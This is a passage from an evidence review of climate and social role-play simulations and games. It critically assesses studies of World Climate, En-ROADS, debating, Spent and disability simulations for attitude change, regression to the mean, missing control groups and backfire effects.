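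About 160 of the Americans in the 2018 evaluation opposed government regulation of markets, a view that often goes with doubts about climate change. Their sense of urgency rose from 0.70 to 0.77, and the share who said humans are the main cause of climate change rose from 65% to 83%. Among supporters of regulation, urgency rose from 0.76 to 0.80 and that share rose from 86% to 91%. The opponents' hope rose from 0.62 to 0.65, which did not pass the strict threshold.

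After the session, supporters of regulation still scored significantly higher than opponents on urgency and on all three kinds of knowledge by the usual 5% standard, though the gap in urgency had halved. Rooney-Varga and colleagues report that the two groups no longer differed significantly, which is true only by the strict threshold. The opponents' effect size for urgency is also uncertain, because the text gives 0.62 while the averages and standard deviations in the results table give 0.50.

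In *Building Consensus for Ambitious Climate Action through the World Climate Simulation* (2021), Rooney-Varga, Hensel and colleagues analysed US sessions with 2,080 participants. They compared people with individualist-hierarchical values, who favour personal freedom, competition and a clear social order, with people with communitarian-egalitarian values, who favour mutual dependence and equality. Individualist-hierarchs started with less knowledge, urgency and intent, but gained significantly more on every measure, especially urgency.

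The two studies probably share some participants, so they are not fully independent. The sessions in *Building Consensus* ran from September 2015 to February 2020, and 24 of the 39 sessions in the 2018 evaluation also took place in the United States during that period.

A ceiling effect could account for part of the difference between the political groups, since communitarian-egalitarians had less room to improve. This is a good explanation for knowledge, where scores were already high, but a weaker one for urgency, where even supporters of regulation averaged only 0.76 in the 2018 evaluation. Some regression to the mean may also remain. A participant in a contrary mood might sound more individualist and less worried on the first survey, then answer both sets of questions more typically on the second.

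There is fairly good evidence that sceptical groups gained at least as much as others. This matters because people often resist a lesson that they feel threatens their identity, yet the group averages showed no sign of backfire. It is still unclear whether any larger gains among sceptical groups occurred because the simulation suits them or because they started lower.

#### Did political values themselves change?

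The study's most surprising finding is that individualist-hierarchs became more communitarian-egalitarian during the session. In conference slides with the same title, Rooney-Varga, Rath and colleagues report an effect size of 0.3 and interpret the change as evidence that people's worldviews can shift when they work together on a shared problem.

Regression to the mean is a serious concern here because the researchers grouped people by their first answers about values and then measured change in the same answers. Regression alone would have moved both groups towards the middle, with communitarian-egalitarians drifting towards individualism. They showed no significant shift, so regression was probably not the only effect.

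Everybody may have moved slightly in the communitarian direction. This shift would add to regression to the mean among individualist-hierarchs and offset it among communitarian-egalitarians. If the two groups started equally far from the middle and communitarian-egalitarians showed no net change, the real shift would be about 0.15, half the reported figure.

The slides also show that 109 of the 529 people who began as individualist-hierarchs ended as communitarian-egalitarians, while 88 of 572 crossed the other way. The net movement was 21 people, or 2% of the total. Many of those who crossed probably started near the dividing line and answered a little differently the second time.

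### The Climate Action Simulation

The Climate Action Simulation has a smaller evaluation. Rooney-Varga and colleagues collected 173 matched surveys, 90 of them from a single group of engineering students at the University of Massachusetts Lowell. Participants' worry rose slightly, the importance they attached to climate change rose by 0.33 standard deviations, and their feeling of being empowered rather than discouraged rose by 0.36.

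Participants did not become significantly more hopeful, more afraid, or more convinced that climate change is happening or that humans cause it. Their intent to reduce their own carbon footprint rose only from 3.18 to 3.23 out of 4, but they became more likely to say they would discuss climate change or take political action.

That last difference may reflect what the session teaches. Players see that a single measure rarely achieves much and that large reductions require policies covering everyone. Someone who has learned this has no particular reason to become more interested in her own footprint. In the one session that included the question, agreement that small cuts by everyone to their own emissions would solve the problem fell from 2.80 to 2.40 out of 5.

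Hope did not rise significantly in the Climate Action Simulation, but this is consistent with the World Climate result. With 140 answers, the data are compatible with effects between about −0.03 and 0.28, which includes World Climate's 0.20. The results on human causes are harder to reconcile. In both simulations, just under three-quarters of players said at the start that humans are the main cause of climate change. That share rose by 11 percentage points in World Climate but did not rise in the Climate Action Simulation, where 170 answers should have been enough to detect a rise of that size. World Climate may spend more time on why the climate is changing, while the Climate Action Simulation concentrates on what to do about it.

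There is also thin evidence that support for particular policies rose in some cases. Among 28 business students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, support for ending fossil fuel subsidies rose from 3.21 to 3.61 out of 4, an effect size of 0.62, but the researchers asked that question in only one of the five sessions. A later conference abstract, *En-ROADS*, also used before-and-after surveys and reports gains in urgency, hope, intent and knowledge of causes among 962 participants in 29 sessions.

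### Keep Cool

Keep Cool is a board game about climate politics in which the players' interests conflict more openly. According to Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin, players choose each round between climate protection that benefits everyone and measures that benefit only themselves. The first player to reach their own targets wins, but if players cooperate too little, the climate can collapse and everybody loses.

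*Polluters learn more*, from Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin, describes a study in which Jasper Meya and Klaus Eisenack surveyed more than 200 German teenagers aged 13 to 16 before and after a climate negotiation role-play and recorded their moves during it. On average, the teenagers felt more personally responsible for climate change after playing, more confident that politics can deal with it and more optimistic about international cooperation.

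Meya and Eisenack used the moves to compare players within the same game. Those who cooperated less became more optimistic about international cooperation than the others did, but less confident in politics. So players need not cooperate much in a game to become more hopeful about cooperation. However, they chose how to play, and teenagers who pollute more in a board game may differ from their classmates in other ways that could explain how their views changed.

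Self-persuasion does not easily explain this finding, because it would lead people to adopt the outlook they had acted out. Perhaps players who polluted saw others protect the climate anyway and concluded that cooperation is more robust than they had thought. If so, what they learned depended on who else was playing.

### What the missing control group leaves open

None of these evaluations had a control group, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the negotiation from the effect of the talk and the graphs. A good lecture with the same graphs might teach people just as much about CO2.

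Rooney-Varga and colleagues reply that research has found little effect from ordinary lectures and presentations on climate change, but they also recommend a direct comparison. One is needed because much of that research is about why years of public information have not changed public opinion, and it doesn't show how an attentive class would answer a questionnaire straight after a lecture. *“Stickier” Learning through Gameplay* (2021) compared a climate card game with an illustrated article and found that the two taught the content about equally well in the short term.

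News probably did not affect the answers much, because participants completed each survey between a few minutes and several days before or after the session. But the short interval makes it easier for people to remember their first answers, and surveys taken so soon can't show whether any changes last. A six-month follow-up did not appear until 2025. The first survey may also have primed participants by showing them what the organisers cared about. Rooney-Varga and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and suggest giving the first survey to only a random half of participants.

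#### Missing answers and volunteers

More than half the participants in the 2018 evaluation are missing from its main results. If their sense of urgency did not change, the average rise across all participants would be about 0.02 instead of 0.05. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, and several checks by the researchers suggest that the average rise was larger than 0.02.

The researchers repeated the regressions without the sessions where fewer than 30% of participants were usable cases, and the results were similar. They also compared sessions with high and low response rates. If mainly enthusiasts had returned the second survey, gains should have been larger where few people responded, but they found no significant difference. This is their most reassuring check, but it is not conclusive, because response rates also depend on practical matters. At one session in Colombia, all 45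 participants returned both surveys, but only 13% counted as usable.

The researchers then compared people who returned both surveys with people who returned only the first. The two groups started with similar levels of urgency and hope, but those who returned both were better educated, knew more about climate impacts and had a stronger intent to act. This check can't detect people who skipped the second survey because the session bored or annoyed them, since their first answers would look like anyone else's.

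Volunteers could also have distorted the results, because 56% of participants had chosen to attend a session or to take a course on climate change or sustainability. The other 44% played as a required part of an unrelated course or programme, and their gains were similar and significant on every measure. This is good evidence that World Climate also affects people who were not already interested in the subject, and it makes the average results more applicable to a staff training day, where attendance is often compulsory. But people who are required to attend could still give the answers they think the organisers want.

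#### Developers who evaluate their own tools

Many of the evaluators helped to make the tools they evaluated. Andrew Jones, a co-author of the 2018 evaluation, works for Climate Interactive. He had earlier published the C-ROADS model with John Sterman and Travis Franck. Members of the project team ran 29 of the 39 sessions. The evaluation of the Climate Action Simulation declares no potential conflicts of interest, although Jones also co-wrote it. The University of Oldenburg names Klaus Eisenack, one of Keep Cool's evaluators, as the game's developer.

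Developers know their own tools best, and few other people have a reason to spend years evaluating them. But an evaluation involves many choices about what to ask, how to group the answers and which result to put in the press release, and even an honest person who believes in a tool will tend to make those choices in its favour. The numbers for the lowest third's gains, for example, are public and correct as far as anyone can tell, but in interpreting them the researchers discussed ceiling effects at length and did not mention regression to the mean.

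Several points also count in the developers' favour. Kenneth Rath, an outside evaluation consultant, co-wrote the 2018 paper. The researchers used a much stricter statistical threshold than they had to and published results unfavourable to the simulation. They also checked whether gains depended on who ran the session. Participants gained more hope with facilitators from the project team than with self-taught ones, but gains in knowledge, urgency and intent did not differ significantly. If the team's enthusiasm had produced those gains, sessions run by outsiders should have shown smaller ones.

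The complete 2018 dataset is online, so independent researchers can test other explanations without running new sessions. For example, they could group participants by their answers to one urgency question and measure the change on a different one. This would reduce regression to the mean caused by chance answers to a single question.

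## Randomised experiments with games and simulations

The World Climate evaluations had no control groups, but researchers have run randomised experiments on related activities, including story games, web simulations, formal debates and video games. Participants tended to move towards the side they had to represent, and they changed their minds about policies they could test in a climate model. Their general views on climate change hardly moved, even after a game that upset them.

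### A game about living through climate disasters

Muradova and Beauvais (2025), in *Promoting Pro-environmental Beliefs and Behaviour*, tested an online text game on 1,738 adults in the United Kingdom in 2021 and 1,290 in the United States in 2022. The game is set about a hundred years from now, and players choose a region to start in, such as London, which faces food shortages, or California, which faces wildfires. After several decisions, players move or reach a "game over", then start again elsewhere, until they have faced fire, flood, drought, erosion and hunger. Every story ends badly whatever the player decides. The game takes 17 to 20 minutes.

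The control group played a similar text game in which a hero fights winged beasts on an imaginary island. Almost everyone in both groups first read the same half-page about climate change and extreme weather. Some of the American controls did not, but their answers were no different. Any gap between the groups therefore comes from the climate story rather than the background information or the fun of playing a game.

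The story had a strong emotional effect. Muradova and Beauvais combined ratings of feelings such as sympathy and concern into a measure of empathy, and climate players scored higher than controls by 1.06 standard deviations in the UK and 0.72 in the US. They also felt sadder, guiltier, angrier and more helpless. But players were rating how they had felt during the game, so these figures mostly confirm that the story about floods was more distressing than the control story about winged beasts. They don't measure whether players were more worried about climate change afterwards.

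The researchers then compared the groups on nine outcomes and found no significant difference on any of them in either country. Four were beliefs, such as whether humans cause climate change and whether it will harm future generations. Three were attitudes to policies, including higher taxes on fossil fuels, and two were willingness to sign a climate petition and to discuss climate change. In the UK, 49% of people who played the climate game wanted to sign the petition, compared with 48% of controls. In the US, the shares were 44% and 42%. American climate players were slightly less convinced than controls that the climate is changing, by 0.13 points out of 5, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

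The samples were large enough that, by a rough calculation, these null results make gains of more than about 0.2 standard deviations unlikely on any of the nine outcomes. A ceiling effect could explain why belief in climate change did not rise in the UK, since controls already averaged 4.31 out of 5, but not the result for personal harm, where controls averaged 2.76.

#### How the control group changed the conclusion

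Before and after playing, participants reported how often they intended to discuss climate change. Afterwards, Americans who had played the climate game averaged only 0.05 points higher than the control group on a five-point scale, with a margin of error about three times that size. Their own average had risen by 0.20 points, a highly significant change, so without a control group the game would have appeared to work.

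In the UK, people who had played the fantasy game also became more willing to discuss climate change. A game about fighting winged beasts is unlikely to have caused this, and Muradova and Beauvais suggest that the half-page of information did. The rise was 0.05 points larger among climate players, a difference that is not statistically significant at the 5% level. The paper's abstract nevertheless presents greater willingness to discuss climate change as an effect of the game in the UK.

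#### Emotion without action

These results cast some doubt on the idea that role-play works mainly through emotion. World Climate players whose sense of urgency rose also tended to report more intent to act, but nobody had varied urgency experimentally. Muradova and Beauvais's experiment produced strong feelings but did not increase intentions to act or support for policy.

The type of emotion may matter, though. Players of the story game could not prevent any of the disasters, whereas World Climate players can renegotiate and watch the projected temperature fall. Muradova and Beauvais suspect that hopelessness discouraged people from acting, and they recommend testing a game in which players can succeed. If such a game raised intent while the original did not, that would be good evidence that people need to see that disaster can be prevented.

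Muradova and Beauvais also argue that the null results come from two opposite effects cancelling out. In the UK, they estimate that empathy raised an index of climate beliefs by 0.52 points and that everything else about the game lowered it by 0.57. This is weak evidence, because they randomly assigned the games but not the empathy. People who already worry about climate change probably feel more when they read about a flood, which makes it look as if empathy had strengthened their beliefs. Since the total effect was close to zero, any gain they attribute to empathy has to be matched by a similar loss attributed to the rest of the game.

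### The climate model without the role-play

World Climate and the Climate Action Simulation combine a negotiation with a computer model, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Landmann, Ziegler and Gaschler (2024), in *Simulating climate policies influences how laypersons evaluate the effectiveness of climate protection*, tested the model without the negotiation. They asked students at a German distance-learning university to spend eight minutes with En-ROADS, looking for a set of policies that would limit warming to 1.5°C. Some explored freely, some got extra information about the settings, and some followed step-by-step advice. A control group spent the same time studying two screenshots, one of the model's starting point and one of a solution. The analysis covered 249 students, who worked alone and had no roles.

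Afterwards, the students rated how strongly nine factors affect the climate, and the En-ROADS users and the controls differed on seven. Users gave lower ratings to taxes on fossil fuels, subsidies for renewable energy, and energy efficiency in transport and in buildings and industry. They gave higher ratings to carbon pricing, new zero-carbon technology, and economic and population growth. None of these differences would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for nine tests, but chance alone would normally produce far fewer than seven.

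Landmann and colleagues think users learned that narrow measures achieve little on their own and therefore came to favour broader ones. Users were also more likely to choose removing CO2 from the air as the most powerful measure. The researchers consider this a mistake because current technology removes very little CO2. They suggest that users chose it out of frustration with the small effects of other policies. A simulation can therefore correct one misconception while introducing another.

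Users and controls gave similar answers about the likely impacts of climate change, the urgency of acting, their own emotional concern and their motivation to act. They also gave similar ratings to nine real proposals from the 2021 Glasgow climate summit and the German government's coalition agreement. But users became much more confident that tools like En-ROADS could help them judge policies, partly because the controls had not used one.

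We would expect this pattern if people learn from consequences. Participants saw in the model how each policy affects the temperature, and they revised their beliefs about those effects. They didn't revise their opinion of a particular coalition agreement, which the model did not evaluate.

The null result for motivation is much less certain than the null results from the story game. If using En-ROADS had raised motivation by as much as intent rose in World Climate, an experiment of this size would have detected the difference only about one time in three. The controls had also seen a solution to the climate problem, which may have motivated them. Since nobody answered the questions beforehand, motivation could have risen equally in both groups without the experiment detecting it. The experiment therefore tests what operating a model adds to seeing its results, and does not measure their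 combined effect.

### Arguing an assigned side

The best evidence that roles themselves change beliefs comes from competitive debating. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) reports field experiments at four international tournaments, two in person and two online, where organisers assigned debaters to a side at random. The 473 debaters came from 58 countries and argued about 19 topics, including free movement in the European Union and the regulation of large technology companies.

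Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debate, the researchers asked them how likely it was that certain factual statements were true. Each statement, if true, would help one side. For the debate on free movement, for example, one statement was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in Europe's passport-free zone. Accurate answers improved the debaters' chances of winning a cash prize, so they had a financial reason to report what they believed.

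Before the debaters knew the topics, the two sides gave the same answers. After 15 minutes of preparation, their answers differed by 7 percentage points (0.26 standard deviations), with each side leaning towards the facts that suited it. The debaters also estimated how likely each side was to win the same debate in other rooms, where their own skill made no difference, and the two sides' estimates differed by 6 points.

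The debate itself did little to bring the sides back together. After hearing an hour of opposing arguments, debaters could list more of them, but the gap in factual beliefs narrowed only to about 5 points, a change that could be due to chance. At the online tournaments, 80% of the post-debate gap remained the next day, although the debaters had argued about another topic in the meantime.

Schwardmann and colleagues also looked at what might protect debaters from this bias. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference. More experienced debaters showed less than half as much bias about facts as less experienced ones, but were just as overconfident about the strength of their assigned case. Tournament judges predicted the bias fairly well, so debaters are probably vulnerable to it even though people in their community know about it.

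The effect on what people were willing to support was weaker. Debaters divided up to 10 euros between a neutral charity and one linked to the topic. Their side made no significant difference to the split before the debate and only a small one afterwards. Across the three outcomes, the average effect was about a fifth of the average in seven earlier laboratory studies. The researchers suggest that laboratory studies use topics on which opinions move easily, and that large effects may be more likely to be published. Effects at the tournaments did vary by topic. In a debate about using private military companies against terrorism, the gap in factual beliefs was more than three times the average.

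### Why organisers should record who played which role

Most role-play simulations assign people to sides, often with less than an hour to prepare. The debating results suggest that playing a role will shift people's beliefs towards the interests they represent, and that hearing the other side won't necessarily undo the shift. Judges who had no side to argue gave answers roughly midway between those of the two teams, so each team seems to have moved by about half of the 7-point gap.

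A survey that reports only the group average can miss these movements. In an AI crisis exercise, for example, six officials might play an AI company's executives and six might play regulators, all estimating before and after the exercise the chance that the company's safeguards will hold. If the executives' estimates rise by 3.5 points and the regulators' fall by 3.5, the average does not change, and the organisers conclude that the exercise had no effect. If ten officials play executives and only two play regulators, the average rises by about 2.3 points. The organisers might then conclude that the scenario reassured people, when the average rose only because more of them played executives than regulators.

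Organisers can deal with this with little effort by assigning roles at random, recording who played each role and reporting results by role. They could also have participants swap sides halfway through, although Schwardmann and colleagues did not test whether swapping cancels the effect.

Debaters differ from most players because they want to win and judges score them on persuasiveness. An official who plays an executive half-heartedly may not build a case at all. The effect should be strongest in exercises where players must defend their side in front of others, as World Climate delegates do in their speeches.

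#### Playing a leader in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict

Similar shifts occur in games closer to political role-play. PeaceMaker is a video game in which the player is either the Israeli prime minister or the Palestinian president and responds to events with diplomatic, economic or military decisions. In an experiment also called *PeaceMaker*, 68 students each played one of the leaders. At the start they viewed Israelis more favourably than Palestinians. Those who played the Palestinian president became more positive about Palestinians and more negative about Israelis.

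A larger experiment, *Playing their game*, randomly assigned 172 people to play one leader or the other for 20 minutes. Their stereotypes of the two peoples also shifted in line with their role.

These results suggest that playing a role can help people understand another party, as organisers often hope. But in the smaller experiment, players who came to feel more positively about the people they represented also came to feel more negatively about the other side. An exercise meant to reconcile two groups could therefore deepen a player's hostility towards the group she didn't play. Results are also less consistent than these experiments might suggest when participants belong to the groups in conflict.

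Demand effects are a greater concern here than in the debating study. A student who has just spent 20 minutes as the Palestinian president can easily guess why someone is asking her about Palestinians, and she loses nothing by giving the expected answer. Debaters risked losing money if they misreported their beliefs. The effect on their attitudes was small when measured through donations rather than a rating scale.

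### What video games do on average

Results vary from game to game, so it helps to average them. A meta-analysis does this across many studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. *Video Games and Attitude Change* (Kolek, Ropovik and colleagues, 2023) combined 119 results, from 58 separate samples with 14,272 participants in total, on whether games with a story change players' attitudes towards the topics the games depict.

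The researchers distinguished explicit attitudes, which people report when asked, from implicit attitudes, the automatic associations that psychologists usually infer from how fast people sort words or pictures. The average effect was 0.24 for explicit attitudes (101 results) and 0.36 for implicit attitudes (18 results). These figures are Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d with a slight correction for small samples.

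Participants who want to please an organiser will find it harder to adjust their reaction times than to tick a different box. If games change implicit attitudes at least as much as explicit ones, then demand effects can't be the whole explanation. But the implicit finding rests on only 18 results, and individual experiments have often found no implicit effect. In *A Path Out* (2025), a study of a game meant to reduce prejudice towards refugees, implicit attitudes moved in the same direction as the other results, but not significantly. Kolek and colleagues also found larger implicit changes with longer play and with games that used stereotypes or gave meaningful feedback, but these comparisons divide up so few results that they are best treated as leads for further research.

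#### Can the average be trusted?

Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, so the average of published results tends to be too high. In *Addressing measurement and evidence quality idealizations in gaming research*, Ropovik (2024) describes how he and his colleagues checked for this bias. They used selection models, which estimate how much more likely significant results are to be published and correct the average accordingly. They also used regression models, which test whether small, imprecise studies tend to report larger effects. They judged the impact of publication bias to be negligible.

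They also looked for errors in the original papers, partly by checking whether reported averages were arithmetically possible. For example, if 20 people give whole-number answers, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a paper that reports 3.47 contains a mistake.

The quality of the studies is a bigger problem. The researchers judged half of them to be at high risk of bias, for reasons such as flawed randomisation, missing answers or poor measurement. Corrections for publication bias don't fix this, because if many of the studies share a weakness that exaggerates their results, the average will be too high even if every study is published.

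The effect of a particular game can also differ widely from the average. In *Can video games change attitudes towards history*, Kolek, Šisler and colleagues tested a game about the expulsion of ethnic Germans from Czechoslovakia after the Second World War. Compared with people who played a similar game on another subject, players became more critical of the expulsion by 0.34 standard deviations on general questions and 0.53 on specific ones. Their implicit attitudes did not change. The climate-story game, which researchers also compared with a similar game on another subject, had no detectable effect on attitudes. One possible reason for the difference is that many players had never thought much about the expulsion, whereas most adults already have an opinion about climate change. AI emergencies may be more like the expulsion in this respect, at least for officials who have not yet taken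 a position.

### Which comparisons with World Climate are fair?

Several of these effects look about the same size as the gains in World Climate, but the numbers measure different things.

| Result | What it compares | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| World Climate, intent to act | The same players before and after | 0.28 |
| Muradova and Beauvais, nine climate outcomes | Climate game and fantasy game | None significant, gains above 0.2 unlikely |
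| Schwardmann and colleagues, factual beliefs | Two opposing sides | 0.26 |
| Kolek and colleagues, explicit attitudes | Average of 101 results | 0.24 |

The debating figure of 0.26 is the distance between two groups that moved in opposite directions, so the typical debater moved by only about 0.13. Comparing it directly with the World Climate figure is therefore misleading. A fair comparison would be between World Climate players in different delegations, such as those representing the United States and India. The evaluations report averages for all players together, so they don't show whether the delegations moved apart.

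The story game is a fair test of whether distressing people about the climate is enough to change their views. Its null results don't imply that World Climate's gains are illusory, because World Climate's players negotiate and see the modelled effects of their decisions. But the story game's control group is still relevant to World Climate, because it shows that a questionnaire and half a page of information can raise people's stated intentions without any climate game.

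The En-ROADS experiment's measures match those of the World Climate evaluation most closely, because Landmann and colleagues took their questions on motivation and climate impacts from it. Users and controls gave almost identical answers about impacts, and a difference as large as World Climate's 0.35 is unlikely. This suggests that World Climate players learned about impacts from something other than operating the model for eight minutes, perhaps the facilitator's talk and maps. The experiment was too small to show whether using En-ROADS affected motivation.

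The large dissonance replication gives a rough idea of how much a control group might reduce the World Climate figures. Students who wrote a neutral essay showed almost half the rise of those who argued for higher fees. If the same were true of World Climate, the effect on intent would fall from 0.28 to about 0.15. This is a guess based on a very different activity, but it is more realistic than assuming that nothing would have changed without the session.

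None of these experiments randomly assigned people to a live role-play or a lecture, which is the comparison that would settle the matter. The number of people needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d, is approximately

n = 2 × (2.8 ÷ d)²

If a role-play raised intent by 0.28 standard deviations more than a lecture, 200 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. If the lecture achieved half as much as the role-play, the difference would be 0.14, and each group would need 800 people, or about 27 sessions of 30. People in the same room also influence one another, so organisers would have to randomise whole sessions and run more than 27 per group. World Climate's evaluators had surveyed 39 sessions by 2017, so a trial on this scale would be demanding but feasible.

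## Cases where simulations failed to persuade or moved people the wrong way

Some simulations have left players with less sympathy, more discomfort or gloomier expectations than the organisers wanted. The best-known cases involve poverty and disability rather than climate policy. The strength of the evidence varies considerably. The evidence for one often-cited backfire comes from 47 students, and a much larger study of the same game found that it worked as intended.

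### Playing and watching a game about poverty

Spent is a free online game in which the player is an unemployed single parent with $1,000 who has to get through 30 days. She picks a job and a home, then makes a series of financial decisions. If her car breaks down, she can repair it and risk missing the rent, or take the bus and risk losing her job for being late. An advertising agency made the game in 2011 to increase empathy for the poor.

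Roussos and Dovidio (2016), in *Playing below the poverty line*, suspected that a poverty simulation might lead players to blame poor people for being poor. Players make every decision themselves, so they might conclude that poor people control what happens to them. Someone who only watches sees the same misfortunes without making the choices.

The researchers randomly assigned 227 American adults to play Spent, watch a recording of someone else playing it, or play a game about preparing a town for a natural disaster. These are the average answers afterwards, adjusted for gender, age, income and political views:

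| Measure (scale) | Disaster game | Played Spent | Watched Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy (1 to 5) | 2.48 | 2.98 | 3.49 |
| Belief that the poor control their situation (1 to 6) | 3.21 | 3.01 | 2.86 |
| Warmth towards the poor (1 to 50) | 32.40 | 34.34 | 36.43 |
| Support for anti-poverty policies (1 to 6) | 4.18 | 4.44 | 4.72 |

Watchers differed significantly from the disaster-game group on all four measures, while players differed significantly only on empathy. But on every measure, players differed from the disaster-game group in the intended direction, by roughly half as much as watchers did or slightly more, so Roussos and Dovidio's conclusion that playing Spent had no positive effect on attitudes towards the poor is too strong. The estimated effect of playing on warmth is 0.20 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.10 to 0.51. That range includes the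 average effect of 0.24 that Kolek and colleagues found for games with a story, and it suggests that any backfire in the group as a whole was probably small. By a rough calculation, the gap in warmth between players and watchers could also be due to chance.

The explanation based on control is also poorly supported here. Players felt more in control of events in the game than watchers did, by 3.42 to 2.53 on a six-point scale, but they did not come to see poverty as more controllable. If the explanation were correct, lasting the full month should have encouraged players to think that anyone can manage on $1,000. Instead, players who did so tended to be slightly more sympathetic, though this tendency was not statistically significant.

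#### The students who became less sympathetic

The backfire appeared in a second experiment, in which 47 students at an Ivy League university played either Spent or a game about recycling rubbish in Cairo. At least a week earlier, they had answered questions about their belief in meritocracy, roughly the idea that people succeed through effort and ambition. On average, the two games led to similar attitudes towards the poor. But among students with a weak belief in meritocracy, those who played Spent were 1.48 points colder towards the poor on an 11-point scale than those who played the recycling game, and blamed the poor more by 0.62 points on a five-point scale. Students with a strong belief in meritocracy were 0.53 points warmer after Spent than after the recycling game, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

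If this result is right, eleven minutes of play turned some of the most sympathetic students against the people the game was meant to help, and their belief in personal control explains the change. However, the 1.48-point effect is 0.94 standard deviations, about four times the average effect of a game with a story, and significant differences within such small subgroups are usually exaggerated. The answers to the meritocracy questions were also not very consistent with one another. Roussos and Dovidio call for a replication with more people.

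Other studies of Spent were more favourable. A news report, *Research uses simulation game to alter beliefs about poverty* (2020), describes experiments with about 600 students. Players became more aware of how circumstances cause poverty and less supportive of economic inequality, which is the opposite of what the control explanation predicts. The researchers still found these effects five months later.

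In *Experiencing poverty in an online simulation*, people who played Spent supported anti-poverty policies more than a control group did and donated marginally more money to a charity for the poor. But they were less likely to sign an online petition for a higher minimum wage. Perhaps some players felt they had already done their part. If the study had measured only attitudes, the simulation would have looked like a success.

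Together, the studies suggest that Spent usually shifts attitudes modestly in the intended direction. The game may backfire among sympathetic players, but this needs testing in larger samples and is not a sound basis for a general theory of simulations.

### Simulating a disability

In a disability simulation, people spend a few minutes using a wheelchair, wearing a blindfold or doing tasks that imitate dyslexia to learn what the disability is like. In *Crip For A Day*, Nario-Redmond, Gospodinov and Cobb (2017) evaluated such simulations with students with and without disabilities. In one experiment, 60 students each went to a station that simulated dyslexia, a hearing impairment or a mobility impairment. In the other, which took place in a laboratory, 50 students each simulated dyslexia, a hearing impairment and low vision.

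After both experiments, students felt warmer towards disabled people. They also felt more confused, embarrassed and helpless, and thought they were more likely to become disabled themselves. Their attitudes to interacting with disabled people did not improve, and in the laboratory they became more uncomfortable about it and expressed more pity. They were no more willing to interview disabled students for a project on making the campus accessible. With only 50 people, though, the researchers would probably have missed a small rise in willingness.

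These are before-and-after results, with no comparison group that skipped the simulation. Demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think the organisers want, could explain the extra warmth. They are less likely to explain the discomfort, because organisers would not usually hope for that answer.

Accounts of this study sometimes overstate its results. After failing at simple tasks, the students in the laboratory unsurprisingly judged *themselves* less competent, which is different from judging disabled people less competent.

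Better evidence on that question comes from blindness simulations. Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven (2015), in *Stumbling in Their Shoes*, found that people who had simulated a disability rated disabled people as less capable of adapting. The National Federation of the Blind's *Disability Simulations* (2017) reports that about half of blindfolded students thought blind people have trouble living independently in their own homes, compared with about a third of students without blindfolds. The blindfolded students also expected to take longer to adjust if they went blind themselves. The federation represents blind people and has reason to dislike such exercises, but a comparison between two groups is stronger evidence than a change within one group would be.

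### How a short exercise can teach the wrong lesson

Silverman and colleagues explain their results by saying that the simulation draws attention to the first difficulties of a disability and away from adaptation. A blindfolded student bumps into furniture and cannot find the door. Her experience is a fair sample of the first ten minutes of blindness, but she generalizes from it to a blind person's whole life. She has no chance to learn to use a cane or rearrange her kitchen, so she underestimates how well people manage after years of practice.

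The same mechanism could operate in any short exercise that shows an unrepresentative part of the situation it simulates. In Spent, that part would be the player's freedom to choose. In a tabletop exercise, it might be the speed of events or the assumptions behind them. Critics of Dark Winter, a 2001 smallpox exercise for former senior American officials, said the disease spread unrealistically fast. Using a computer model doesn't remove the problem. Czauderna (2026), in *Exploring the Potential of Digital Games for Climate Education*, notes that the rules of climate games reflect positions on human agency, technology and government, so players may absorb those positions along with the science.

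Researchers can test this explanation. If it is right, players should err towards whatever the exercise exaggerates. People with little experience of the real situation should be affected most, since they have little else to go on. Adding the missing part should reduce the error.

The blindness results fit the first prediction well, but the main results for Spent do not. The second prediction has a hint of support. Nario-Redmond and colleagues found that frustration, guilt, anxiety and depression were greatest among students who met disabled people less than once a month, although these are emotions, not beliefs about what disabled people can do. The third prediction is the most useful to organisers and has the least evidence. In an article from CU Boulder, Silverman suggested that a better simulation would teach people good strategies for adapting to blindness. An experiment could randomly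 assign groups to either the usual blindfold exercise or one that adds half an hour of cane training and a talk with a blind teacher. If the extra training removed the gap in beliefs about independence, it would be strong evidence for the mechanism.

To show that a simulation taught the wrong lesson, researchers also need to know the right one. They can compare students' beliefs about blindness with the lives of blind people. But they have no comparable record of emergencies caused by advanced AI, so they can only check what players conclude about present facts, such as which agency has the legal power to shut down a data centre.

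### Climate games that discourage players

A player can also learn that a problem is serious and decide that nothing will help. Fate of the World, a strategy game from 2011, could have this effect. According to CreaTures' *Fate of the World*, the player is president of a global environmental organisation and sets policies in twelve regions, trying to reach 2120 with the climate and societies intact. She loses if the world warms by more than 3°C, human development falls too far or the regions lose faith in her.

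*Grim FATE* (Waddington and Fennewald, 2018) compared players of this game with a matched control group, 33 people in all. Before and after, participants drew concept maps showing how they thought causes and effects in the climate are connected. The two groups' maps differed significantly, which Waddington and Fennewald interpret as evidence that the game encourages people to think of climate change as a system. Interviews afterwards showed that what players had learned varied and depended partly on whether they accepted the game's model of the climate.

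The game was also very difficult, and some players came away fatalistic. The study can't show whether they became less willing to act, because concept maps measure understanding, and the researchers interviewed players only after the game and had no control group. Fatalistic remarks after losing may also express annoyance with a hard game. Waddington and Fennewald conclude that games like this one need effective teaching alongside them.

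Muradova and Beauvais's climate-story game gives better evidence on intent. It left players feeling more helpless than the control group but no less willing to sign a petition or discuss climate change. So feeling helpless during a game does not necessarily make people less willing to act afterwards, at least when the game takes 20 minutes and the player has no colleagues in the room.

A frightening game doesn't necessarily reduce hope, either. *Gameful interventions for pro environmental attitude change* describes a test of Plasticity, a video game that stresses what people stand to lose but allows a hopeful ending. Its 37 players became more aware of the threat in the short term and more hopeful in the long term. This was only a before-and-after comparison, but World Climate players, who can also recover from a failed first round, became slightly more hopeful too. Failure may discourage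 people mainly when the session ends on it, but nobody has tested this by stopping some sessions after the first round.

Losing hope in a policy that does little is reasonable. Organisers should worry more if a player concludes that no policy would work when, in the model, several together would.

### What research on corrections adds

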